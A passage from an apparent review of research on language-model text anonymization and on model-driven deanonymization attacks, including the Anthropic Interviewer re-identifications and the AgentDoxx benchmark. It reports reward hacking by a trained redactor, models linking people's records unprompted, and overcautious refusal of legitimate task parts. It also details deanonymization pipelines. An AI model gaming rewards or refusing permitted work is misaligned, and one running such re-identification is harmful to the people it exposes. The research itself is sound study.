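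Shao and colleagues tested on 200 synthetic samples with five rounds of editing. The attacker's first guess was right for 43.3% of traits after the original loop on untrained Llama, and for 36.3% after AgentStealth, while utility rose from 0.74 to 0.79. The small model came within three points of its teacher, DeepSeek-V3, which got the attacker down to 33.6% with the improved loop, at a utility of 0.69. Nearly all of the gain came from copying the examples, since the figure was already 37.4% before reinforcement learning, and a further drop of one point on 200 samples could easily be noise. They give the prompt for the final attacker but don't name the model, so it's unclear whether AgentStealth was tested against an attacker it hadn't trained against.

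**GRASP** starts from SEAL's first stage and replaces preference learning with reinforcement learning. For each text, the small model writes eight rewrites. A frozen copy of the same model attacks and grades them, and training then makes the ones that beat the group's average more likely. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, set the reward as

reward = 0.9 × privacy + 0.1 × utility,

privacy = 0.7 × (1 − share of traits still guessed) + 0.3 × (1 − attacker's average confidence in those guesses).

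A rewrite gets −1 if its utility falls below 0.55, or if it is less than half or more than twice the original's length. These details are meant to prevent *reward hacking*, or earning the reward without doing the task. Without a length limit, the model learned to write almost nothing. Without a confidence term, the eight rewrites often tied, so the model had nothing to learn from and the attacker still scored 62.6%, about the same as on the unedited comments.

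Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh report that when the reward penalized only correct guesses, the model kept the revealing detail and reworded it just enough to mislead its own weak attacker. A stronger attacker could still recover the detail. This would matter for AgentStealth, whose reward has the same form. The mechanism is plausible, but the experiment provides little evidence for it. Their paper compares 43.0% leakage on the hard texts under this reward with 37.7% for the full system, but those figures come from different rounds. At the same round, the two versions were never more than two points apart. The full system's second-round score on those texts also differs between the main results (37.9%) and this comparison (43.6%).

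GRASP's strongest feature is its test against an attacker that had no role in training, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The team repeated the main comparison with SEAL using two more outside models, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, as attackers. The texts were SEAL's two test sets, so SEAL was also tested against an unfamiliar attacker.

| Method, at its best balance of privacy and utility | Attacker's accuracy, ordinary comments | Utility | Attacker's accuracy, hard texts | Utility |
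|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.0% | 1.00 | 78.1% | 1.00 |
| Loop with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 0.88 | 46.5% | 0.90 |
| Loop with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.88 | 45.4% | 0.88 |
| SEAL, Llama 8B | 26.2% | 0.79 | 42.0% | 0.80 |
| GRASP, Llama 8B | 26.0% | 0.82 | 37.9% | 0.78 |
| GRASP, most private round | 19.5% | 0.68 | 33.2% | 0.71 |

Both trained models hid much more than the loops on commercial models did, but preserved less of the text. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh combine the two effects by subtracting the proportional loss of utility from the proportional fall in the attacker's accuracy. On this measure, GRASP scored highest on the ordinary comments and roughly tied with Gemini and Claude on the hard ones (0.294, against 0.301 and 0.299). GRASP also beat SEAL on both sets under all three outside judges. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the lighter, cheaper models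 in their families, so these results don't show that an 8-billion-parameter model can match the best large ones.

The reward explains why GRASP removes so much. If a comment leaks two traits, a rewrite that hides both with a utility of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.96, while a rewrite with a utility of 0.9 that leaves one exposed, with the attacker 60% confident, gets only 0.51. As long as the model stays above the floor, the reward gives it little incentive to preserve the writer's meaning. On the ordinary comments, the score for preserved meaning fell from 0.77 after one round to 0.37 after five.

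SEAL's utility is also uncertain. Its developers scored it at 0.89 after two rounds, while GLM-5 gave it 0.79 at the same point. When Duan and colleagues compared SEAL with RLAA, SEAL scored 0.46 on the synthetic conversations and 0.63 on the health posts. Their columns for readability and meaning appear to be switched, but that would not change the average. The gap may exist because SEAL trained mostly on one-line comments and the conversations are whole paragraphs. If so, a data holder with long documents should expect to retrain the model. Someone who wants to protect other kinds of information should also expect to retrain it, since GRASP learned only eight personal traits and its developers haven't tested it on others, such as health or political views.

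Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh estimate that running their 8B model locally costs about 1% as much as using GPT-4o, but it was slower. A full round, including the model's attack on its own text, took 13.8 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 3.4 to 5.6 seconds for the commercial services.

### Telling the redactor what the text is for

All of these systems measure utility by general qualities, such as readability or closeness to the original, but people usually share a text for a narrower purpose. A researcher may need the diagnosis and not care about the prose, and a recruitment site may need the candidate's occupation, which most of these systems try to hide.

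*Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) introduced RUPTA, a system that adds a second critic to the loop. The attacker makes K guesses at the person's name. The privacy score is the position of the right name in that list, or K + 1 if the name isn't there, so a larger K makes the test stricter. The second critic, a *utility evaluator*, rates how confidently a reader could still draw the conclusion the text is meant to support, for example that its subject is a footballer.

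The loop ranks versions of a text by privacy score and uses utility score only to break ties. While any of the K guesses is right, the redactor is instructed to hide more. Once privacy reaches its maximum, the redactor is instructed to recover utility without losing privacy. It also sees its earlier versions and their scores, so it can restore a phrase that it cut too early.

Yang and colleagues tested this on celebrity biographies from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. They aimed to hide each celebrity's name and keep the occupation.

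| Method | Attacker names the person | Occupation classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 99.6% |
| Azure's masking tool | 78.2% | 92.5% |
| Original loop | 52.9% | 92.0% |
| RUPTA with GPT-4 | 52.7% | 96.0% |
| RUPTA with Llama 3 70B | 64.0% | 95.8% |

RUPTA with GPT-4 hid people no better than the original loop, but halved the errors about occupation. With both, the attacker still named more than half of the people. Celebrities are an unusually hard case because a model may have been trained on text about them. RUPTA also needs the true name and occupation while it runs. The data holder normally has the name, but may not have a correct occupation label for every document or know in advance what researchers will want from the documents.

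*Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the data holder specify both what to hide and what to keep. It leaves the model unchanged and searches for a better prompt, starting from a single sentence that only asks for an anonymized version of the text. The local model tries the current prompt on a few examples, receives scores for privacy and utility, and proposes a revised prompt. If the revision scores better, it joins a pool, and the search drops any prompt that another one beats on both privacy and utility. When progress stalls, the feedback gets more detailed and can include what the attacker guessed and why. The search tries prompts on 111 examples, uses another 111 to choose between them, and stops after 1,500 model calls.

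The learned prompts are readable. For example, the one for medical exam cases tells the model to keep every finding a doctor would need for the diagnosis and to change the writing style aggressively. The approach also gives the data holder a range of prompts, some favoring privacy and others usefulness, so the balance can be changed later without starting again.

The team compared its best local model, Qwen3 30B, with GPT-5 running the original loop and with GPT-5 following a human-written prompt for each task. Each cell lists privacy, then utility, both out of 100.

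| Texts | To hide / to keep | Learned prompt, Qwen3 | Original loop, GPT-5 | Hand-written prompt, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Name / occupation | 65.5 / 100 | 78.0 / 92.1 | 63.6 / 100 |
| Synthetic comments | Traits / wording | 22.5 / 94.4 | 64.0 / 57.6 | 18.3 / 88.1 |
| Court cases | Marked passages / meaning | 92.3 / 56.2 | 59.9 / 42.5 | 99.3 / 48.6 |
| Chatbot prompts | Personal details / quality of reply | 98.0 / 79.3 | 94.2 / 46.0 | 99.1 / 72.7 |
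| Medical exam cases | Writing style / diagnosis | 24.6 / 45.9 | 24.4 / 45.8 | 10.7 / 45.5 |

The learned prompt did far better than the loop on court cases and chatbot prompts. In both, privacy means hiding items already on a list, but the loop's attacker was built to guess traits, so it was probably looking for the wrong things. The hand-written prompt did about as well as the learned one on both, which suggests that most of the gain came from telling the model what the task was. The search automates that step and lets a smaller model perform comparably.

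On the synthetic comments the loop hid far more. A privacy score of 22.5 means that the attacker still guessed the trait correctly more than three times in four. The search reached that score because it tries to raise the unweighted average of privacy and utility, so a text that is 94% intact can offset a lot of leakage. A data holder with a firm privacy requirement would want RUPTA's ordering instead, and Loiseau and colleagues list such rules as future work.

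One of their examples shows how precise an edit has to be on these comments. A writer mentions that cooking in advance helps on busy "uni days". Using its learned prompt, Qwen3 changed this to "weekdays" and left nearly everything else alone, and the attacker could no longer tell that the writer had a degree. Google's Gemma wrote "school days" and Mistral's model wrote "academic days", and both phrases still revealed the writer's education.

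Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the final texts wherever the test needed a language model, and it seems to have supplied the scores during the search too. The learned prompts were therefore tested on new texts but against the same attacker, which may make their results look better. The search also sent rewritten versions of the 222 examples to an outside company before anyone knew whether they were safe to share, a problem that the team acknowledges. The GPT-5 methods had not faced Gemini before the test. On the 239 test biographies, Gemini named 26% of the people after RUPTA and 22% after the original loop, a difference that could be due to chance. RUPTA again kept more of the occupations (98.3% against 92.1%).

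Seven people from the team's own organization also rated the outputs on 100 biographies and chatbot prompts, without knowing which method had produced them. They thought the learned prompt had hidden enough in 89% of cases and the GPT-5 loop in 58%. They judged that the learned prompt had avoided adding unsupported facts in 81% of cases and the loop in only 42%, even though the loop's original instructions forbid inventing anything.

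## Should a revealing detail be removed or replaced with a false one?

The unsupported facts in the original loop's output were mistakes, but other systems invent details on purpose. Suppose a hospital pharmacist writes, "My hospital in Leeds ran out of insulin twice last winter." A redactor has three options for hiding the city.

| Edit | Result | Attacker looking for the city | Researcher studying shortages |
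|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | My hospital ran out of insulin twice last winter. | Gets no help from this sentence | Learns of a shortage somewhere |
| True generalization | My hospital, in a city in the north, ran out of insulin twice last winter. | Has a short list of cities | Learns of a shortage in the north |
| Plausible falsehood | My hospital in Plymouth ran out of insulin twice last winter. | Guesses Plymouth | Records a shortage in the wrong city |

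The false detail reads as naturally as the original and misleads the attacker, but it also misleads everyone else, and a hospital in Plymouth may have to explain a shortage it never had. It must also fit the rest of the text. If the pharmacist later mentions weekend walks in the Yorkshire Dales, the attacker has a reason to doubt the Plymouth location. Wen and Li (2026) found in *AgentDoxx* that some attackers that used search dismissed such contradictions as transcription noise.

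### Steering the attacker to a wrong answer

In *IncogniText*, Frikha, Walha and colleagues (2024) insert false details as part of the adversarial loop. They argue that planting false hints misleads an attacker more effectively than removing true ones. Their system handles one trait at a time.

1. The writer picks a false target value, or the system draws one at random. For a 30-year-old it might be 45.
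2. An attacker model guesses the trait and explains its reasoning.
3. If the guess is right, the redactor receives the reasoning, the true value and the target. It rewrites the comment as if someone with the target value had written it.
4. The loop stops as soon as the attacker guesses wrong, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The original loop is meant to stop when the attacker can't infer anything more, while this one stops when the attacker guesses wrong. This takes fewer rounds on average (1.3, against 1.9). But if the system's own attacker guesses wrong at the start, the system releases the text unedited, and a stronger attacker might guess correctly.

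Frikha and colleagues tested IncogniText and the original loop on the same 525 synthetic conversations and 196 real Reddit posts. The results below come from Phi-3-small, a Microsoft model.

| Texts | Measure | Unedited | Original loop | IncogniText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic conversations | Attacker's accuracy | 71.2% | 43.2% | 7.2% |
| Synthetic conversations | Utility (0 to 100) | 100 | 98.8 | 92.2 |
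| Real posts | Attacker's accuracy | 73.0% | 40.8% | 12.8% |
| Real posts | Utility (0 to 100) | 100 | 98.0 | 87.5 |

The 7.2% figure is optimistic because Phi-3-small was the redactor, the attacker in the loop and the final examiner. When other models did the editing, Phi-3-small correctly guessed 13.5% to 15.4% of the traits in the synthetic conversations, which is probably the fairer range. Nearly all of the gain came from the false target, which cut the attacker's accuracy from 36.0% to 9.5% under the same stopping rule. Also telling the redactor the true value lowered it to 7.2%.

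Utility fell mainly because the judge model treated the planted hints as hallucinations. Frikha and colleagues reply that the writer wants those hints there. That defense is fair for someone disguising their own Reddit comments, but it wouldn't work for a hospital releasing notes for research.

The team also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a personal device, on IncogniText's edits. Training lowered the attacker's accuracy from 40.8% to 18.1% and utility from 94.3 to 88.2.

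An attacker who knew nothing would score higher than 7.2%. IncogniText removed at least 90% of the correct guesses on every trait except income, so the attacker can have been right about the writer's sex at most one time in ten, while a coin toss would be right about half the time. An attacker who knows how the system works can therefore read "woman" in the text and conclude that the writer is a man. Traits with more possible values take more posts to work out. With four income bands, three posts by one writer that point to three different false bands would leave only the true one.

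Frikha and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with several texts by one person could infer a true value from its absence. They suggest drawing the target value from all possible values, including the true one, but leave this to future work. The target would then reveal nothing about the writer, provided that the rewriting also removed every clue to the true value. Some writers, however, would end up publishing their real trait.

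### Ignorant, or confidently wrong?

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an attacker has no idea or firmly believes something false. *Sanitization or Deception?* (Paudel, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) calls the first case privacy and the second deception. In one of its examples, a user announces the birth of a first child, which suggests an age between 25 and 30. Removing the words "first baby" widens the plausible range to 25–40. Adding a mention of university exams makes the attacker confident that the user is about 21.

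They separate the two results with a pair of measures, which they adapted from earlier work on information leakage. Both compare the attacker with one who knows only the topic of the conversation, since a topic such as sports already suggests an answer about gender. For each topic k, let

- pₖ be the attacker's confidence in its best guess from the topic alone,
- aₖ be the share of its guesses that are right once it has read the texts,
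- cₖ be the average confidence it states in those guesses, from 0 to 1.

Then

empirical average objective leakage (E-AOL) = average over topics of log₂(aₖ / pₖ),

empirical average confidence boost (E-ACB) = average over topics of log₂(cₖ / pₖ).

In the paper's notation, −log₂ pₖ is a separate term called min-entropy, which measures uncertainty using only the most likely answer. E-AOL measures how much the text improves the attacker's guesses, and E-ACB measures how much it raises the attacker's confidence. On both measures, 0 means the text added nothing beyond the topic, 1 means a doubling and −1 a halving. Low scores on both indicate privacy, while a low E-AOL with a high E-ACB indicates deception.

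Suppose an attacker reads ten posts about commuting and guesses each writer's income band. From the topic alone, it would guess "middle" with confidence 0.5. After a redactor edits the posts, the attacker's beliefs about a typical writer are as follows.

| Edit | Low | Middle | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True generalization | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Planted falsehood | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

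After generalization, the attacker guesses "middle" with confidence 0.40. If it is right about four of the ten writers, E-AOL and E-ACB are both log₂(0.40 / 0.50) = −0.32, so it is slightly worse off than if it had known only the topic. After the falsehood, it guesses "low" with confidence 0.80. If it is right about one writer in ten, E-AOL is log₂(0.10 / 0.50) = −2.32, but E-ACB is log₂(0.80 / 0.50) = +0.68. By accuracy, the falsehood wins by 10% to 40%. By confidence, the attacker has become surer of itself while being wrong nine times out of ten. (A falsehood that worked every time would send E-AOL to minus infinity, so the measure suits imperfect deception better.)

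Paudel and colleagues had three models rewrite synthetic Reddit-style comments under two instructions. One was to generalize and invent nothing, and the other was to plant subtle cues to a different value. In both cases, a single prompt had the model rewrite the text and check its own work as an attacker. For honest rewriting, this used about a fifth of the tokens the original loop needed, with no significant difference in protection. Llama 3.3 70B then attacked all the texts. These are its results on gender for the texts it had also rewritten.

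| Text | E-AOL | E-ACB |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| After honest rewriting | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After deceptive rewriting | −0.89 | 0.23 |

On the original texts, the attacker was right about 1.5 times as often as would be expected from the topic alone. Honest rewriting removed almost all of that advantage, along with the attacker's extra confidence. After deceptive rewriting, the attacker was right only about half as often as would be expected from the topic, but it was nearly as confident as it had been on the original texts.

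The other results mostly agree. Honest rewriting lowered both measures for all three models and all four traits (age, gender, income and relationship status). Deceptive rewriting always left the attacker more confident than honest rewriting did, though the gap was small for DeepSeek-R1 32B, the least effective of the three at deception. Paudel and colleagues also claim that deception often raised confidence above its original level, but their evidence is weak. They rely on a test for a fall in confidence, and not finding a fall does not show a rise.

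A model instructed not to mislead seems mostly to obey, at least about the trait it is hiding. This is consistent with the unsupported facts in Loiseau and colleagues' study, because an invented detail need not concern a protected trait. But the confidence scores are numbers a model gave when asked, and the attacker didn't know that anyone had edited the texts.

### Staying truthful

*Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues, 2024) uses an attacker to decide how vague a true statement has to be. Its system, INTACT, starts from a document with the revealing details already marked. For each detail, a language model writes five broader terms and sorts them from most to least specific. For "Catholic", these might include "Christian", "monotheist" and "believer in a particular faith".

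The same model then acts as the attacker. It sees the whole edited document with one candidate in place and gets five guesses at the original words. INTACT keeps the most specific candidate for which every guess fails. In one example, the model could not guess "Catholic" from "monotheist", so "monotheist" stays. If the attacker guesses the original from all five candidates, the system uses a label such as LOCATION instead. Names and code numbers always become labels, partly because an invented name might belong to a real person.

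The test of INTACT used 1,268 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, with Mistral 7B as the model. The comparison was a script for Presidio that has GPT-3.5 fill each tag with an invented detail of the same type. Human raters judged 93.2% of INTACT's replacements truthful, against 19.7% of the invented ones. The invented details also changed the nationalities of people in the cases, from Turkish, Polish and British to Brazilian, Canadian and Mexican, so anyone using the altered rulings to study who brings cases to the court would get the wrong answer.

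Keeping the text truthful reduced privacy only slightly in this test. A small classifier tried to match each sanitized ruling to one of 2,536 people and was right about 10% of the time under every method. INTACT was less than one point worse than deleting the details. To test utility, the team grouped 127 of the rulings by content and scored how closely the groups matched those of the originals. INTACT's text scored 80 out of 100, text with invented details scored 66, and text with the details deleted scored 30. The classifier is a weak attacker by current standards, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the 10% figure.

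About 15% of INTACT's replacements were true but no vaguer than the original, as when "unemployed" produced only synonyms such as "jobless". For 22% of the details, the attacker could still guess the original from any of the five candidates. Writing candidates for 127 rulings took about three hours on one graphics card, and testing them with attacks took 15 to 20 times as long. INTACT also edits only details that are already marked, so it would leave the left shark in place unless a person or another model had marked it.

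### What false details cost, and which uses can bear them

Besides steering an attacker, false details can help hospitals hide real names that detection software misses. The software always misses a few, and these stand out when every other name is blacked out, but they may pass as invented if the other names have been replaced with false ones. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes Stanford's use of this approach, known as "hiding in plain sight", on clinical notes.

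Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* that most tools that insert false details use the same substitute throughout a document, so if "Marta" has become "Clara" everywhere but one place, the surviving "Marta" is easy to spot. Their tool instead picks a new name at about half of the mentions. They count a document as leaking if the missed real details outnumber the most repeated fake. In simulations where the software missed 0.1% of identifiers, the share of leaking documents fell from 27.1% to 0.1%. With 0.5% missed, it fell only from 94.2% to 57.7%. The method also makes a patient's name change partway through the note, which human readers would surely find confusing. Modern language models handled this well in the team's tests, though older software sometimes did worse.

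But a false detail can harm other people. In the pseudonymized version of Marta's sentence, Clara Benning, a train driver in Molby, calls a clinic about her second seizure. If only one woman in Molby drives trains, her employer may wonder whether she is fit to work. Wen and Li make the same point about attackers that use search, since a false trail to an unrelated person shifts the harm to that person. A false detail can also harm the writer, for instance when a company that profiles its customers puts her in the wrong group.

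A notice can prevent some of this. Osborne and colleagues' tool adds a header to each file, warning that the identifying information is synthetic and that any match with a real person is unintentional. A data holder could do the same for cities, so that researchers would know not to count shortages in Plymouth. But the attacker can read the notice too, and once it ignores Plymouth, the false city protects the pharmacist no better than a deletion would. Steering works only on readers who believe the false detail, and a public release can't warn researchers without also warning attackers. A notice weakens hiding in plain sight less, because a reader who knows that nearly all the names are false still can't tell which one is real.

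False details are therefore tolerable where nobody will draw conclusions from them. People who train software to find names in clinical notes need realistic names, but not the patients' own. A study that needs only the time between events can use false dates, as long as every date in a patient's record is shifted by the same number of days. Someone posting under a pseudonym can reasonably claim to be ten years older, but a layperson giving medical advice should not claim to be a nurse.

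False details are riskier in medical case reports, because a reader may rely on one when treating the next patient. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, as quoted by MDedge, asks authors for assurance that de-identifying changes "do not distort scientific meaning". Science Editor (2021) advises journals to print only the details essential for understanding a report, which favors removing a detail over replacing it. The same reasoning applies to court rulings, and to the pharmacist's post if anyone uses it as evidence of where insulin ran short.

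## What can an attacker with web search recover from anonymized text?

Most of the attackers described so far had only the text and what they had learned in training. A *searching attacker* is a model that can also run web searches and combine the results with the text. Suppose a redactor replaced "Leeds" with "a city in the north" in the post by the pharmacist whose hospital ran out of insulin twice last winter. A model without search can list northern cities, but a searching attacker can look for news reports and hospital board papers about insulin shortages, and may find only one northern hospital that had two. If she also mentions giving a talk about the shortages, a conference programme may print her name, even though her post contains no direct identifier.

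Search also matters for the Ostby calculation. Marta's job, sex and year of birth probably made her unique, but only someone with a register of residents could have used them to find her. The web is an incomplete register of people, with much more about professors and company founders than about train drivers. How easily someone can be identified from a text therefore depends partly on what other people have put online. The redactor can't see that material in the text, and it keeps growing after release.

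In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) argue that language models use the same clues as a skilled investigator and mainly make deanonymization cheaper. Their agent, a model that decides for itself what to search for next, cost between $1 and $4 per person.

To check the agent's answers, the researchers needed people whose names were already public. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a forum for programmers and start-up founders, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarized each user's posts and removed names, account handles and personal websites. The agent then named 226 of the 338 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and named nobody in 86 cases. Its *recall*, the share of people it named correctly, was 67%. Its *precision*, the share of the names it gave that were correct, was 90%.

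In two smaller tests on Reddit users, the agent correctly named 13 of 25 academics and gave five wrong names. Among 36 people who had asked for software career advice, it correctly named nine and gave one wrong name. All of these people had made their identities public at some point. The summaries also kept universities, cities and colleagues' names, which a careful redactor would have cut, so the results apply to people who remove little more than their names.

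### Matching profiles in bulk

The agent relies on commercial search engines that researchers can't inspect, so Lermen and colleagues also built an attack that doesn't use the web. It searches a fixed pool of candidates for one person, in four stages.

- **Extract.** A model condenses each person's posts into a summary of identifying details.
- **Search.** Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers, arranged so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and picks out the closest candidates.
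- **Reason.** A stronger model compares the candidates on this shortlist and chooses one.
- **Calibrate.** The system scores how likely each match is, and the attacker discards matches below a chosen score.

Raising the cut-off in the last stage gives fewer but more reliable names, so the team reports recall at a fixed precision.

They compared this with an attack that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov published in 2008, which linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public IMDb profiles. The attack counts the details that two records share and gives more weight to rare ones.

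| Task | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | 2008 method, at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a LinkedIn user's Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts in the main film forum to the same user's posts in smaller film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match a Reddit user's older comments to the same user's comments from at least a year later | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

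The paper's headline figure is a recall of up to 68% at 90% precision. This is close to the 67.3% for the split Reddit histories and the 68.3% on the LinkedIn task when the team cut the pool to 1,000 candidates.

The 2008 method scored near zero on forum posts, but it was designed for tables. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, ran it on the Netflix data again, with a pool of 1,000 users and deliberately blurred dates and scores. Given only two of a person's ratings, it found the right user 56–60% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5, with plain instructions and no special programming, did so 79.2% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 did so 53.3% of the time. With eight ratings, all of them scored at least 97%. On tables, then, the main gain from language models is that nobody has to design the attack. On forum posts, the old method had too little to work with,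 because it relied on a few features that Lermen and colleagues extracted from the text, such as employers and programming languages.

The film forums provide the fairest comparison in the table because both methods started from the same titles, ratings and dates. The new attack identified fewer than one in ten people there. At 90% precision, its recall rose from 3.1% for users who had mentioned only one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

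Recall falls slowly as the candidate pool grows. On the LinkedIn task, it dropped from 68% with 1,000 candidates to about 55% with 89,000, and the researchers extrapolate that it would be 45% with a million. The recall figures are probably too high for people who are trying to hide, because two halves of one person's Reddit history probably resemble each other more than a public account and a secret one would, and the models may have seen some of the posts in training.

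### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

In December 2025 Anthropic redacted some details from 1,250 interviews and published them. In the interviews, an AI interviewer asked professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, had her first matches within a day of the release (Northeastern Global News, 2026). In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected the 24 scientists who seemed to be describing published work and had a model with web search look for the publications. It found the right one for six. Some were theses, which have a single author, so finding the thesis identified the interviewee. The model was equally confident about a seventh match, but Li rejected it because the project still seemed to be under review. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

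The AI interviewer made participants easier to identify. Some were vague at first, and its follow-up questions drew out the methods, timelines and team details that matched a paper. The same conversations include criticism of colleagues, doubts about the speaker's own technical skills and uses of AI that may break an employer's or a journal's rules.

Li told Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the data down. The company replied that participants had consented to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Consent may have entitled Anthropic to publish the interviews, but it doesn't make them anonymous. Li points out that the interviewer had assured participants in the general workforce group that nothing they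 shared would be "personally attributed to you", which many people would take as a promise of anonymity. Anthropic clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by January 8, 2026. A spokesperson told Northeastern Global News that the company follows rigorous de-identification protocols in research where participants expect anonymity.

Other teams have since attacked the same interviews and reported different counts.

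| Study | Interviews attacked | Counted as identified | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who described published work | 6 | The model found the publication, and Li confirmed the match by hand |
| Ko and colleagues | The scientists' interviews | 6 | Several clues and public evidence pointed to one person |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | The agent named a person, and a human judged the match |
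| *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* | All 1,250 | 53 | Evidence pointed to one person or a small group, such as a paper's authors |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | The agent named the same person in at least three of four runs |

The counts differ largely because the teams counted different things. Li's 25% and the 27% from Lermen and colleagues are rates among scientists who had talked about their own research, the easiest people to find. Among all 125 scientists, the rates are about 5% and 7%. Across all 1,250 interviews, mostly with people who don't publish papers, the rate is 3–4%.

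The last two counts come from Li's own group and differ because they define success differently. A paper with four authors could count toward the 53, but Wen and Li required one name that kept coming up. Their first pass produced a confident answer for 124 interviews, but in 60 of these the agent had only found the Anthropic dataset itself, and in three it had found a business. After a second try at those 60, the agent had confidently named an individual for 72 interviews. About four in ten of these names did not hold up when the team ran the same attack again, which left 42. A differently framed attack added one more.

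A name that a model gives repeatedly can still be wrong, because the model may make the same mistake four times. None of the teams had confirmation from the participants. Lermen and colleagues count two of their agent's 11 names as errors because the transcripts contradicted the people's academic profiles, and they say nobody can fully verify the other nine. Ko and colleagues can't tell whether their six people are the same as Li's, because neither team discloses names. The counts could also rise even if the models don't improve, as scientists publish the work they described in 2025.

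Ko and colleagues did confirm one identification, in a different set of texts. They masked names, email addresses and file paths in 30 ChatGPT conversations from their own research group, and an agent with web search correctly named one member. They could check the answer because the group had at most 12 possible users. No single message identified the person, but the agent combined a rough location, an affiliation, a research topic and the dates of career events. The other conversations supported only a partial profile.

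The same team also used search histories that AOL released in 2006. They chose 40 with recurring places, jobs or interests, excluding any in which users had searched for their own names. The agent proposed ten people whom the team could match to public evidence. Those users typed their queries about health, money and legal trouble two decades ago, when nobody could have run such an attack cheaply.

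### AgentDoxx, a test with known answers

Wen and Li built AgentDoxx because there is no answer key for checking guesses about who gave the real interviews. They started with people who had hosted question-and-answer sessions on Reddit's r/IAmA forum and linked to web pages about themselves. One model collected facts from those pages. For each person, another wrote an interview about AI at work in the style of Anthropic's, mentioning some of those facts in passing. Reviewers then checked the interviews that two models had flagged for problems and removed direct identifiers. This produced 822 synthetic interviews. Thirty evaluators who tried to tell these from real Anthropic interviews were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

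The team ran 15 configurations (models with particular settings) and told each to identify the speaker in every interview. Those with web search could run up to ten searches per interview, and the team filtered out results from the forum where it had found the speakers. The best five correctly identified the speaker in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Two of the five, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no company can monitor or block every such attack.

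Three open-weight models identified 15–28% of the people without search, because they had learned enough about them in training. GPT-4.1 Mini, a smaller and older model, identified 2.8%. Training knowledge also helped the attackers that could search. In nearly half of its successes, Kimi K3 searched for the right name before any result had shown it, then used the web to check. When rerun on those interviews without search, the model still got 81% of them right. Removing details that someone could look up would therefore not protect people the model had learned about in training.

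For the rest, the difficulty is finding the right page. When the person's name appeared in a search result, the attackers named that person 91.2% of the time, but even the best configuration found such a result in only 53.3% of the interviews. More searching did not reliably help. The five best configurations were almost equally accurate, although the slowest took six times as long as the fastest.

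The 47–48% figure counts an interview as solved if the right name is anywhere among the attacker's suggestions, even if the others are wrong. For the six strongest configurations with search, only 18–45% of the suggested names were correct. Someone attacking thousands of texts would have a long list of names and no way to tell which were correct.

Filtering by the models' own confidence ratings largely solves that problem. When the team kept only the names that these six models had rated "high" or "very high", 89–97% were correct. This filter excludes many interviews, but an attacker who isn't looking for a particular person can ignore those. Kimi K3 gave a confident name for 39.4% of interviews with search and 12.3% without, and more than 90% of those names were correct in both cases.

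Some models' confidence ratings were less reliable. Names that Gemini 3.1 Pro rated "very high" were correct 97% of the time, but those it rated "high" were correct only 44% of the time. Without search, DeepSeek-V4 Flash became overconfident, and the precision of its "very high" names fell from 99% to 55%. An attacker would have to test a model on people whose identities are known, as Wen and Li did, before trusting its ratings.

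These people are far easier to find than most because all 822 had sought an audience. They include 128 journalists, 121 filmmakers and 101 chief executives or founders. Averaged over the configurations, the attackers confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. An actor shares public credits with the rest of the cast, while a professor's university, research area and publications together tend to fit one person. The 3.4% that the same researchers found among Anthropic's real participants, with a smaller model and a stricter rule, is probably a better guide to the risk for an ordinary office worker.

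### Identification that nobody asked for

A model may also identify someone when the user doesn't want it to. Ko and colleagues tested this with InferLink, a set of 180 exercises. Each gives a model two tables of ten records, one anonymized and one with customer numbers or similar labels, and only one person appears in both. In one version, the user asks a business question, such as whether customers who write reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the two records anyway in 77% of cases, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. When the user asked for a match without naming anyone, Claude 4.5 found it in 92% of cases and GPT-5 in 85%.

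Real datasets have more than ten rows and many near matches, so these rates would not apply to a company's full records. They do show that models differ a lot in how readily they link people unprompted. A standing instruction to avoid linking people cut Claude's rate on the business questions from 77% to 7% and barely reduced the share of tasks it completed. But when the user named a particular customer to look for, the same instruction cut the share of tasks Claude completed from 99% to 45%, because the model also refused legitimate parts of the work.

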